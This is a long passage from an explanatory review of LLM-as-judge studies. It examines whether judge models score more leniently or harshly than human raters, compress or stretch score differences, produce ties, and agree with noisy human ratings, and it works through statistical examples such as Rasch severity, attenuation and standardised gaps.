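Some judge models show no offset from clinicians. *Artificial Authority*, a review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes a study in which Croxford and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini score summaries of patient records on nine attributes. The median difference from clinicians' scores was zero, and the intraclass correlation was 0.82. The average difference could still be nonzero, but the model clearly did not inflate most of its scores.

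### Accepting good work and bad

Pass-or-fail verdicts make leniency easier to locate because researchers can count a judge's errors on good and bad work separately. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models give feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting it as invalid if it was wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

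Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so this weakness barely affected the usual measures. On this mix, a judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and rejects 25% of invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. It would pass 94.4% of the feedback, an offset of only about two percentage points from the share that is valid. If half the feedback were invalid, the same judge would pass 85.5% of all feedback, and the offset would be more than 35 points.

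The judge would become severe if more than about 95% of the feedback were valid, because its wrong rejections would then outnumber its wrong acceptances. Gemini 2.5 Pro becomes severe at a much lower share of valid feedback. It rejected 53.5% of invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of valid feedback. At those rates, it would pass 81% of a mix that is 92.5% valid, which is more than 11 points too few. Jain and colleagues describe the judges as too agreeable, which is fair for most of them, but whether a judge is generous or severe depends on how much of the feedback is valid as well as on the judge.

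*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with much easier material, found a similar imbalance. Judge models marked trivia answers as correct or incorrect, with reference answers to compare against. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on these answers, so differences in taste could explain little of the disagreement between models and people. The researchers assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some fixed probability, and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability $P_+$, whether or not it is. A $P_+$ above 0.5 indicates leniency. They estimated $P_+$ at 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.90 for Llama 3 70B, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, a model built for judging.

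The best judges nevertheless made more false rejections than false acceptances. This can happen even when a judge leans towards accepting answers, if enough of them are right. With GPT-4's estimates of 0.87 for $P_c$ and 0.69 for $P_+$, the judge accepts about 9% of wrong answers and rejects about 4% of right ones, so it will make more false rejections in total if more than 69% of the answers are right. The false acceptances were concentrated among incomplete answers. In a check of one weak model's answers, GPT-4 rejected 98% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave only part of the required answer.

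### Student essays

The strongest evidence that judge models rate more harshly than people comes from Sunkavalli's audit of 2,377 essays in two languages. On the 977 Portuguese essays, scored from 0 to 1,000, 11 of the 12 judges gave lower scores than the human graders. The judges differed from the human graders by −88 points on average, ranging from +30 for Llama 3.3 70B to −189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet those two judges had almost the same correlation with human scores, .50 and .53.

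The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from websites where students submit practice work, and little is known about the graders. The other 1,400 essays, in English, provide a firmer reference because two trained raters scored each one independently. Sunkavalli scored these with 11 judges, having lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. All 11 were harsher on average than the trained raters, by 11.6% to 31.4% of the scale. They were also harsher on all four essay sets, each with its own writing task. The two human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale.

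How harshly a judge scored one set of essays poorly predicted how harshly it scored the other. Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese, scored the English essays below the human raters by 19% of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harshest in Portuguese, was in the middle of the group in English. Rewording the English instructions also changed the order of the judges considerably, though a similar change in Portuguese had little effect. The judges' replies had to be too short to include reasoning before the scores, and judges that reason at length might behave differently.

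Sunkavalli also checked the judges for compression, using a second human rater to avoid being misled by regression to the mean. He grouped the English essays by the first rater's score and compared the judges' scores with the second rater's. On two of the four sets, all 11 judges became harsher relative to the second rater as the essays improved, which is genuine compression. On one of those sets, the median shift was 0.72 points on a scale spanning five. As a control, Sunkavalli made the same comparison between the two human raters, and the slope had the opposite sign.

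The third set showed no compression, and the fourth, made up of long narrative essays, showed the reverse, with judges harshest on the weaker essays. Judge models therefore show compression on some writing tasks, but not in general.

Judge models can also rate more harshly than people on text other than essays. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested recent judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on seven sets of responses with ordered ratings. All three judges gave lower average ratings than the human raters on six of the sets, including essays by language learners, replies from AI assistants, long answers to questions and whole conversations. Letting the judges reason longer, or replacing them with the same companies' more expensive models, didn't change that result. On the learner essays, people gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases,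 while no language-model judge did so in more than 4.2%.

Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that human raters follow conventions that the rubric leaves out. For example, the top level for grammar described the writing as native-like. A judge model might apply that literally and give a lower score to an essay with a couple of slips, while a trained rater knows that examiners routinely forgive them. They thought of this explanation after seeing the errors and haven't tested it. They propose giving the judge models sample essays for each level, or replacing labels such as "native-like" with features a reader can observe.

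Writing style may also affect whether models rate more generously than people. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model and human scores for school answers in several subjects. Qwen 2.5 72B consistently scored essays with informal or non-native phrasing below the human scores, but it gave most mathematics answers near-perfect scores regardless of changes in their style.

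### Separating a harsh rater from weak work

Sunkavalli could compare the judges' averages directly because every judge scored the same essays. Many grading schemes divide the work among raters, and then a low average may mean either a harsh rater or a weak batch of essays. The many-facet Rasch model separates these by estimating them together. In its usual form,

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k)$$

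The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater $j$ gives response $n$ a score of $k$ on criterion $i$, rather than the next score down. Each term on the right pushes those odds up or down:

- $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response. Better responses are more likely to earn the higher score.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the criterion. If few essays do well on argument and most do well on spelling, argument has the higher difficulty.
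- $\alpha_j$ is the severity of the rater. It lowers the odds of the higher score by the same factor for every response.
- $\tau_k$ is the threshold for score $k$, which captures how hard it is to move up from $k-1$ to $k$ in particular.

All four are measured in logits, the logarithms of odds. The scale has no natural zero, so Sunkavalli set the human reference's severity to zero and measured each judge against it. Severity ranged from −0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B to 2.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Suppose the other terms total 1, so that the human reference favors the higher of two neighboring scores by 2.7 to 1. Llama would favor the higher score by about 4 to 1, while Sonnet would favor the lower one by nearly 4 to 1. Sunkavalli's version of the model also includes a term for differences between repeated runs.

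The model gives each rater a single severity, so it can't represent a judge that is lenient on weak essays and severe on strong ones unless researchers add further terms. It also assumes that a rater's scores on different criteria are independent once its terms are accounted for. Sunkavalli's judges violated this assumption because their scores on the five criteria were too similar. The audit therefore uses the model only to describe the ratings and checks its conclusions against plain averages, which put the judges in the same order.

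### When severity means a higher bar for hate

The same model can be confusing when a high score means something bad. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied it to hate speech, using 50,070 social media comments that more than 11,000 people rated on ten questions, including whether a comment is insulting, dehumanizes its target or calls for genocide. Here $\theta_n$ is how hateful the comment is, so higher ratings mean more hate, not higher quality. A severe rater has a higher bar for calling a comment hateful, and so in everyday terms is going easier on whoever wrote it.

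Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of 70 heavily rated comments, and the difficulty of the ten questions, at values estimated from human ratings. They then estimated the severity of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were less severe than the median person, so they were quicker to call a comment hateful. Because a high rating here means that a comment is more hateful, not that it is better, this result does not group the models with either the lenient health judges or the severe essay judges.

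Across a wider group of 33 models, severity correlated with a general index of capability at 0.52. More capable models tended to have a higher bar for calling something hateful. This moderate correlation accounts for about 27% of the variation, and models from the same company could differ greatly. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that changes in training, the spread of reasoning models or better judgment of nuance might explain the relationship. The relationship is not a reason to expect more capable models to rate the quality of an essay more harshly.

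The models' severity also varied between questions. They were especially likely to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, but on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, they were generally stricter than their overall severity would predict. After examining the largest disagreements, the researchers concluded that the models read these specific questions literally but applied the general label broadly. Putting the genocide question first and the sentiment question last also made the four least capable of the nine models significantly less likely to give hateful ratings.

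Some of the models' thresholds were also out of order. Each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the last, so $\tau_k$ should rise with $k$. If the threshold for moving from 2 to 3 is higher than the one for moving from 3 to 4, 3 is never the most likely rating at any level of hatefulness. The models' thresholds were in order on four questions, including those on sentiment and respect, but had no consistent order on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. The genocide question had the same problem with human raters, and the collection's creators had reduced its five answers to two.

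The response categories for the violence question were out of order, but agreement statistics would not have revealed this. The models agreed well with one another on the question, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76. An average rating on such a question is hard to interpret, because moving up one category doesn't reliably mean that the comment is more hateful.

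### What predicts the sign of the offset?

The quality of the work is probably the best predictor of whether a judge model will rate more generously than people, though not a dependable one. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The prompts included how common each grade was at the university, which should have helped keep the judges' averages near the human ones. All three still marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low. Judges like these would therefore look lenient on a course full of struggling students and severe on one full of excellent students. However, each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the pattern.

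Sunkavalli's narrative essays are one exception, and decompiled code is another. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, the judge rated the names in raw decompiler output more harshly than a human rater did, giving them an average of 1.10 for clarity compared with the human's 2.05. The two nearly agreed on the cleaned-up code, where the judge averaged 4.65 and the human 4.60.

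How generously a judge rates also seems to depend on the criterion. Judges were often strict on details they could check, such as dosing, and generous on matters of impression, such as a message's likely effect on public health. The arthritis judge's smallest offset was on factual consistency and its largest was on whether the treatment was appropriate. This pattern comes from a handful of studies that weren't designed to test it, and the trivia judges don't fit it well, since they were given the correct answers and still accepted many incomplete ones.

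Two judge models can also apply the same rubric differently. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o score four models' answers to 40 cases about treating blood vessels. Out of 480 points, Claude gave its own answers 441 and GPT-4o gave them 446, but Claude gave Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers 431 and GPT-4o gave them 273. Gemini had answered several questions as if they were about a different patient. Claude's scores were consistent with giving partial credit for good reasoning, while GPT-4o gave such answers almost no credit. The study had no human scores, but because the two totals for Gemini were 158 points apart, at least one must differ by 79 points or more from any score an expert would have given.

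A model's name therefore doesn't help much to predict how far its ratings will be above or below people's. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), two Gemini models were harsher than human graders on ninth-grade essays but not on twelfth-grade ones. A new version of the same model can also shift the average rating, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000 in Sunkavalli's audit.

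Judges don't seem to favor machine-written text in general. They were more generous to the chatbots' health messages than to the students' essays, but Rao and Callison-Burch's judges were also severe on AI assistants' replies. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than three volunteer raters did, and work produced with Claude 0.15 points higher. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

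Sometimes the way researchers process the human scores determines whether a judge appears harsher than people. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Decider, a model from the company Perplexity that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. On the learner essays, it scored 0.23 levels below the raters' average. When the researchers rounded the human averages to whole levels, with halves going up, the gap doubled to 0.46 levels. With halves going down, Decider scored only 0.004 levels above the human ratings. The rounding rule made this much difference because almost half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels.

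None of these studies had the same judge models and the same trained raters score both human-written and machine-written work of similar quality on one rubric. Without such a study, it is hard to tell how much of the contrast between health advice and student essays comes from the text and how much from the human raters.

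## Do judge models miss differences that people detect?

Judge models do miss some differences that people detect, but fewer than their narrow range of scores suggests. A judge that gives almost every answer a 7, 8 or 9 out of 10 may still rank the answers in roughly the right order, in which case the narrow range matters little to a developer. Ties are a bigger problem because equal scores don't help a developer choose between two particular answers, though averages over many answers can still show which system is better. A judge has missed a difference only if collecting more scores from it wouldn't reveal that difference. Neither a narrow range nor many ties is enough to show this, although studies often draw that conclusion from them.

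### Ties between single responses

Ties are very common when a judge rates each response on its own. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve judge models rate, without a reference answer, responses to 5,000 prompts from a public dataset. Each prompt had one response that GPT-4 had preferred and one that it had rejected. The preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, but some judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave the rejected ones an average between 7 and 8.

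On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raises this to 92.6%, so Llama 70B tied 42.5% of pairs and scored the rejected response higher in the other 7.4%. The same subtraction gives the figures below for seven of the twelve judges, including Llama 70B.

| Judge | Preferred response scored higher | Tie | Rejected response scored higher | Correct when not tied |
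|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 87% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 8.4% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 74% |
| Llama 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 24.7% | 57% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 55% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 20.6% | 60.3% | 19.1% | 52% |

The two Llama models scored about the same share of pairs as ties, but on the remaining pairs, the larger one agreed with GPT-4 87% of the time and the smaller one only 57%. The number of ties is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can detect a difference. Llama 70B scores coarsely but judges fairly well. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, does hardly better than chance even when it doesn't give a tie.

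A finer scale reveals a real preference behind some ties but not others. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the ratings on a 1-to-10 scale, and Llama 70B's ties fell from 42.5% to 27.1% of pairs. Its correct verdicts rose by 11.1 percentage points and its wrong ones by 4.3, so it was usually right about the pairs it could now separate. InternLM's ties fell from 69.0% to 33.8%, but its correct verdicts rose by 17.4 points and its wrong ones by 17.8, so it was wrong about the newly separated pairs about as often as it was right.

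Reported accuracy can also hide ties. If researchers break each tie at random, about half the ties count as correct, and Llama 70B's 50.1% becomes about 71%. A reader who sees only the 71% can't tell whether the judge ranked the other 29% of pairs wrongly or gave many of them equal scores.

The ratings also varied from run to run. Each judge rated every response ten times, with some randomness in its output. The most consistent judges gave their own most common score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. When most scores lie within two or three points of each other, a one-point change can create a tie or reverse the order of two responses.

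These results measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. Some of the tied responses may have been equally good, and a person rating them separately might also have given them the same score. Girrbach and colleagues showed that ties and high scores are common, at least among open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not that the judges missed differences that people had detected.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

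Doctors use the clock-drawing test to screen for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four models score 597 drawings by Americans aged 65 and over, with about 100 drawings at each human score.

GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of the drawings. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people had scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 5s even less often, to only three of those 100.

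Any imperfect rater would show some of this pattern. An error on a drawing that deserves a 5 can only be downward, and grouping drawings by their human score adds regression to the mean. The study's control, a smaller vision model trained on thousands of human-scored clocks, is subject to both effects. It erred toward the center of the scale on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. The slope of GPT-5's scores against the human scores was only 0.049 lower than the trained model's (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096). GPT-5 also made larger errors overall, which would by itself produce more errors toward the center. GPT-5 probably does favor the center of the scale, but much less than the raw counts at 0 and 5 suggest.

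GPT-5 could distinguish between drawings that people had scored 0 and those they had scored 1. It gave the same score as people to 35% of the drawings in the first group, and it gave a 0 to only 2 of the 100 in the second. It applied a stricter standard for calling a drawing unrecognizable, so a developer could correct much of the error by moving the cut point.

The results at the top of the scale are more worrying. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 drawings that people had scored 5, and to 26 of those that people had scored 4. This suggests that GPT-5 didn't detect whatever led people to choose a 5 over a 4, in which case more drawings wouldn't help. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to reluctance to give 5s, since the model was clearly able to give them, but a judge that was only reluctant would still give more 5s to the better drawings. This is the best evidence in these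 studies of an undetected difference between single responses, though it's based only on how often GPT-5 gave a 5, and its average scores for the two groups could still differ.

Seeing examples helped GPT-5 score the best and worst drawings, but it still misscored many of them. The researchers showed it 30 scored drawings, five for each score, before asking it to rate a new one. It then gave a 5 to 52% of the drawings that deserved one, up from 22%, and a 0 to 41% of those that deserved a 0, up from 35%. The researchers also suspected that medical wording in the prompt made the model cautious, but when they removed that wording, GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 5% of the best drawings, so that explanation looks wrong.

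Under the paper's screening rule, a score of 3 or lower counts as impaired, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 doesn't change the result. The paper nevertheless argues that these errors fall where they matter most for patients. The serious errors are scores of 3 or lower for drawings that people scored 4 or 5. GPT-5 gave such scores to 19% of those drawings, and the newer GPT-5.4 gave them to 55%.

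Judges can also compress their scores by crowding them at one end of the scale. On the essays by English learners that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the judges crowded their scores at the low end. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the lowest level in 376 of 1,548 ratings (24%), while people gave it in only 11 of 3,096 (0.4%).

To measure the compression, Rao and Callison-Burch calculated the slope of each judge's levels against the human labels. Across six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary, the slopes ranged from 0.29 for Jev to 0.44 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev is a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text, so it isn't a language-model judge in the usual sense. Comparing one human rater with the other in the same way gave a slope of 0.50.

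That makes the judges look only a little more compressed than people, but the comparison is too kind to them. The human slope of 0.50 is low because the two raters disagreed, and it compares one rating with another. The judges' target was the average of both ratings, which contains less noise. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a single rating has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of two has a reliability of

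$$\frac{2 \times 0.50}{1 + 0.50} = 0.67$$

A judge whose scores rose by a full level for every level of true quality would therefore show a slope of about 0.67. Dividing the observed slopes by 0.67 gives roughly 0.4 to 0.7, so these judges' scores rose by about half a level for each level of true quality. This estimate is a little rougher because the human averages were rounded to whole levels. Gemini's scores were 0.59 levels below the human labels for the weakest band of essays and 1.09 levels below for the strongest, so its gap between the two bands was half a level smaller than the human gap.

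Jev did much better at ordering the essays. Averaged over the traits, the rank correlation was 0.481 between Jev's levels and the average of the two raters, and 0.483 between the raters themselves. This comparison also favors the judge, for the same reason as before, but Jev was clearly not far behind a single trained rater at putting essays in order. It did this even though its most common answer was level 2 whether people had given a trait a 3, a 4 or a 5. Jev would often give two essays the same level, but averages over many essays would still show which of two groups was better.

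Compression varied a lot by trait and judge. For conventions such as spelling and punctuation, the slope was 0.54 for Gemini and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But DeepSeek's slope for how well the essay held together was 0.48. A single compression figure for each judge leaves out most of this variation. Compression also varied in Sunkavalli's audit, where only two of the four English essay sets showed it.

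### Gaps between systems

Developers usually care more about systems than about single responses. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment. The official examiners gave 37 points out of 100 to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 8 to Bielik, a small Polish model. The pass mark was 50.

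GPT-4o then marked the same three texts using the same criteria, with a correct legal analysis for comparison. It gave 88 points to GPT-4.1, 90 to Claude and 85 to Bielik. The paper compares the judge's five-point range with the examiners' 29-point range, but these ranges come from different pairs, because the judge ranked Claude first and the examiners ranked GPT-4.1 first. The examiners put GPT-4.1 29 points ahead of Bielik, while the judge put it only three points ahead.

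| Criterion (maximum points) | Examiners: GPT-4.1 | Examiners: Bielik | Judge: GPT-4.1 | Judge: Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 4 | 27 | 25 |
| Flow of logic (10) | 7 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 | 3 | 8 | 8 |

Legal provisions account for much of the judge's leniency but for none of the gap it missed between GPT-4.1 and Bielik, because the examiners gave both models 0 points for them and the judge gave both 28. Most of that gap comes from the construction of the judgment. Bielik's text lacked a complete header, a proper identification of the parties and the panel's signatures, and the examiners gave it 1 point, compared with 18 for GPT-4.1. The judge gave both texts 15, although these faults could be caught with a checklist and don't involve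 subtle legal reasoning. Claude's text also had no signatures, and the judge gave it 18 points while the examiners gave it 10.

The judge used a very narrow range, and it gave two texts the same score for construction when the examiners had placed them at opposite ends of the scale. It is harder to say whether the judge would also miss the overall difference, because the study reports only one total per text, and a standardised gap can't be calculated without a measure of spread. A three-point difference would be clear if GPT-4o's totals varied by half a point from run to run, but not if they varied by five. The judge put Bielik last, as the examiners did, but a random ordering of three texts would do that one time in three. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

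*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) provides enough data to calculate the standardised gap. It compared three systems that write mathematics and science activities for secondary schools. The first used a single prompt, the second passed the work along a pipeline of specialised AI agents, and the third had several agents write drafts, discuss them and revise them. Twenty teachers and a judge model rated all three systems on the same rubric, worth up to 11 points.

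The teachers' average totals were 10.05 for the discussion system, 9.55 for the single prompt and 9.05 for the pipeline. The judge's were 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1, so it ranked the systems in the same order. The teachers' standardised gaps below use standard deviations derived from the published confidence intervals.

| Systems compared | Teachers' gap | Teachers' standardised gap | Judge's gap | Judge's standardised gap |
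|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion and pipeline | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Discussion and single prompt | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Single prompt and pipeline | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The judge reported smaller gaps than the teachers in every row, but its standardised gaps were larger in the first two rows because its scores varied so little. On these figures, a developer would need fewer ratings from the judge than from the teachers to tell whether the discussion system was best. However, the judge rated only ten activities per system, and none of its three gaps would pass an ordinary significance test for separate samples. The variation in the teachers' scores also includes disagreement among 20 people, which a single judge can't show. The safest conclusion is that the totals give no sign that the judge was less sensitive than the teachers, despite its high and narrow scores.

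The teachers' scores differed significantly between systems on only one criterion, whether the activities supported active learning (p = 0.014). The judge gave full marks on that criterion to all 120 activities it rated, including 90 from other versions of Gemini that the teachers never saw. This is a complete ceiling effect, so rating another thousand similar activities would be unlikely to reveal a difference.

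The teachers may not have detected a real difference. Their agreement on this criterion was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.05, and their agreement over all the criteria combined was slightly worse than chance. One p-value of 0.014 among four criteria is only modest evidence of a difference.

The teachers' written comments were much clearer than their scores. They praised the discussion system for its creativity, real-world settings and worksheets. They found some of the pipeline's activities generic and complained that some involved very little student interaction, which is close to what the active-learning criterion was meant to capture. Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge was less discerning than the teachers. That seems right for active learning, but the rubric had no criterion for creativity or ready-made worksheets, so even a perfect judge couldn't have recorded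 them. The teachers' scores didn't reflect them well either. It would be fairer to ask the judge for written comments too and compare those with the teachers'.

### Systems of nearly equal quality

A judge can rank a mixed group of systems well and still be unreliable at comparing the two a developer is choosing between. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) compared eight automatic evaluations with the rankings of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which, ignoring ties, is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then recalculated it using only pairs whose scores on the automatic evaluation were close.

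The table below shows two of the eight benchmarks. MT-Bench uses absolute ratings out of 10. AlpacaEval has a judge compare each system's answers with a fixed reference model's and reports how often the system wins. The version shown here adjusts for answer length. The last column converts the correlations into approximate shares of pairs.

| Evaluation | Pairs included | Kendall's correlation | Pairs in the same order as the human ranking |
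|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | All | 0.788 | 89% |
| MT-Bench | Less than 1 point apart | 0.583 | 79% |
| MT-Bench | Less than 0.5 points apart | 0.349 | 67% |
| MT-Bench | Less than 0.3 points apart | 0.216 | 61% |
| AlpacaEval | All | 0.869 | 93% |
| AlpacaEval | Less than 10 percentage points apart | 0.730 | 87% |
| AlpacaEval | Less than 5 percentage points apart | 0.517 | 76% |
| AlpacaEval | Less than 2 percentage points apart | 0.196 | 60% |

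According to Xu and colleagues, recent papers typically report improvements of about half a point on MT-Bench and two percentage points on AlpacaEval. For gaps of that size, the evaluation agrees with the human ranking about 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A reported gain of 1.5 points on AlpacaEval is therefore probably weak evidence that people would rank the new method higher.

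But this doesn't show that the judges missed differences that people could see. Chance matters most in pairs with close scores, so looking only at those pairs would lower the correlation even for a very good judge. The number of prompts alone could account for much of the fall. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and if each verdict is a simple win or loss, the difference between two systems that each win about 30% of the time has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, which is larger than a two-point lead. MT-Bench has only 80 two-turn questions. If scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess, the standard error of a difference is about 0.22, and a gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. More prompts would reduce both standard errors without any change to the judge.

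Human votes also leave the order of similar systems uncertain. Xu and colleagues took about 55,000 published votes from the website and ranked the systems by how often people preferred them to one fixed reference model, which is AlpacaEval's method with people in place of the judge. The resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the official one, depending on the reference model. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those in the table, because they cover different systems.

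The choice of reference model can create a floor, much as the top of a rating scale creates a ceiling. If the reference is far better than two weak systems, both lose almost every comparison, so their win rates are close to zero whichever of the two is better. The human votes fit this explanation, since a version of GPT-4 was the worst of ten reference models for reproducing the whole ranking but the best for ranking the strongest quarter of the systems. The pattern was much less clear when a judge model made the comparisons.

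To test directly whether judges miss differences that people detect, researchers would pick pairs of systems that people separate with confidence, measure the standardised gap in human ratings, and see whether the judge needs more responses to find the same difference. Xu and colleagues instead started from the judge's scores, because those are what a developer has. Their results are a good reason to distrust small leads, but they don't measure which differences people detect and judges miss.

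### Gaps wider than the human ones

Judge models don't always shrink differences. FLASK, one of the test sets that Girrbach and colleagues used, has 2,001 human ratings and 2,001 GPT-4 ratings on a 1-to-5 scale. GPT-4's ratings were lower on average than the human ones (3.62 against 3.81) and more spread out (a standard deviation of 1.32 against 1.10). Part of the gap in spread may come from averaging several people's ratings, which narrows the human spread, and part may be noise in GPT-4's ratings. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models always crowd their scores together.

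In the decompiled-code study mentioned earlier, *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, language models cleaned up source code that a decompiler had reconstructed from finished programs. Such code is hard to read, partly because the original names are gone. A judge model and one human rater scored the results. The judge ranked the versions much as the human did, but the gap between versions was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's.

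The judge exaggerated some differences less than others. For the clarity of names, it scored the cleaned-up code 3.55 points above the raw code, while the human scored it 2.55 points higher, so the judge's gap was only about 1.4 times as large. Nearly all of the excess came from the judge's lower scores for the raw code, because both raters put the cleaned-up code near the top of the scale, which left little room for disagreement.

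A developer who relied on this judge would pick the right version but overestimate the improvement. If people rated the new version half a point higher, a judge that stretches gaps by a factor of 2.8 would rate it 1.4 points higher, which might be enough to justify an expensive change that users would barely notice. A wider gap also doesn't make a judge more sensitive if the scatter of its scores grows in proportion.

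With only one human rater, the comparison can't show whether the judge exaggerated the gap or this person was unusually reluctant to give raw decompiler output the score of 1 it deserved.

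## When judge and human ratings disagree, which should be trusted?

Human ratings are the usual standard for checking a judge model, but they are sometimes unreliable. If annotators agree closely and the judge disagrees with them, the judge's rating is probably wrong. If the annotators disagree among themselves, their scores can't show whether the judge is right, and researchers need other evidence about the quality of the responses.

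### How human errors limit agreement

A judge can't correlate perfectly with scores that contain random errors, even if its own scores are perfect. Let $R_h$ be the reliability of the human scores (the share of their variance due to real quality) and $R_j$ that of the judge's. If error-free scores would have a correlation of $\rho$, researchers will observe

$$r = \rho\sqrt{R_h R_j}$$

The attenuation formula gives the highest correlation two raters' scores can show, given each rater's reliability. If a single annotator has a reliability of 0.5 and the judge has a reliability of 0.9, that maximum is √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67. A judge with an observed correlation of 0.60 looks mediocre, but dividing by 0.67 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.89.

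Averaging several annotators raises this limit. If each has a reliability of $R$ and their errors are independent, the average of $k$ annotators has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

Nine annotators with a reliability of 0.5 each produce an average with a reliability of 0.9. If a judge's ratings correlate at 0.60 with those of one such annotator, the same ratings would correlate at about 0.80 with the average.

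The correction assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the annotators' errors. If the judge and the annotators both overrate long answers, the shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction inflates it further.

### Noisy and consistent human scores

Graders of German law exams often disagree. *BenGER* cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and only 42% of the marks fell within one point of that exam's average. In the benchmark's own test, three reviewers scored each of 45 case solutions out of 100 without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. A solution's highest and lowest scores were 23.9 points apart on average.

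The scores from the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, differed from the reviewers' average by a mean of 10.8 points per solution. Its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so its average over all 45 solutions was only 0.01 points below the reviewers'.

Much of that 10.8-point gap probably comes from disagreement among the reviewers. If the scores for one solution follow a bell curve, an average range of 23.9 among three reviewers implies a standard deviation of about 14. Even a judge that always gave the true score would then differ from the average of three reviewers by about 6.5 points. By the same reasoning, one reviewer would differ from the average of the other two by about 14 points, and the judge would differ from that average by about 12. So there is little reason to prefer a single reviewer's score to the judge's.

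The reviewers may deserve more trust on solutions written by models, where the judge's ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.64. The two disagreed mainly about presentation and about conclusions that a solution reached through different legal reasoning from the reference solution, and such reasoning can be sound.

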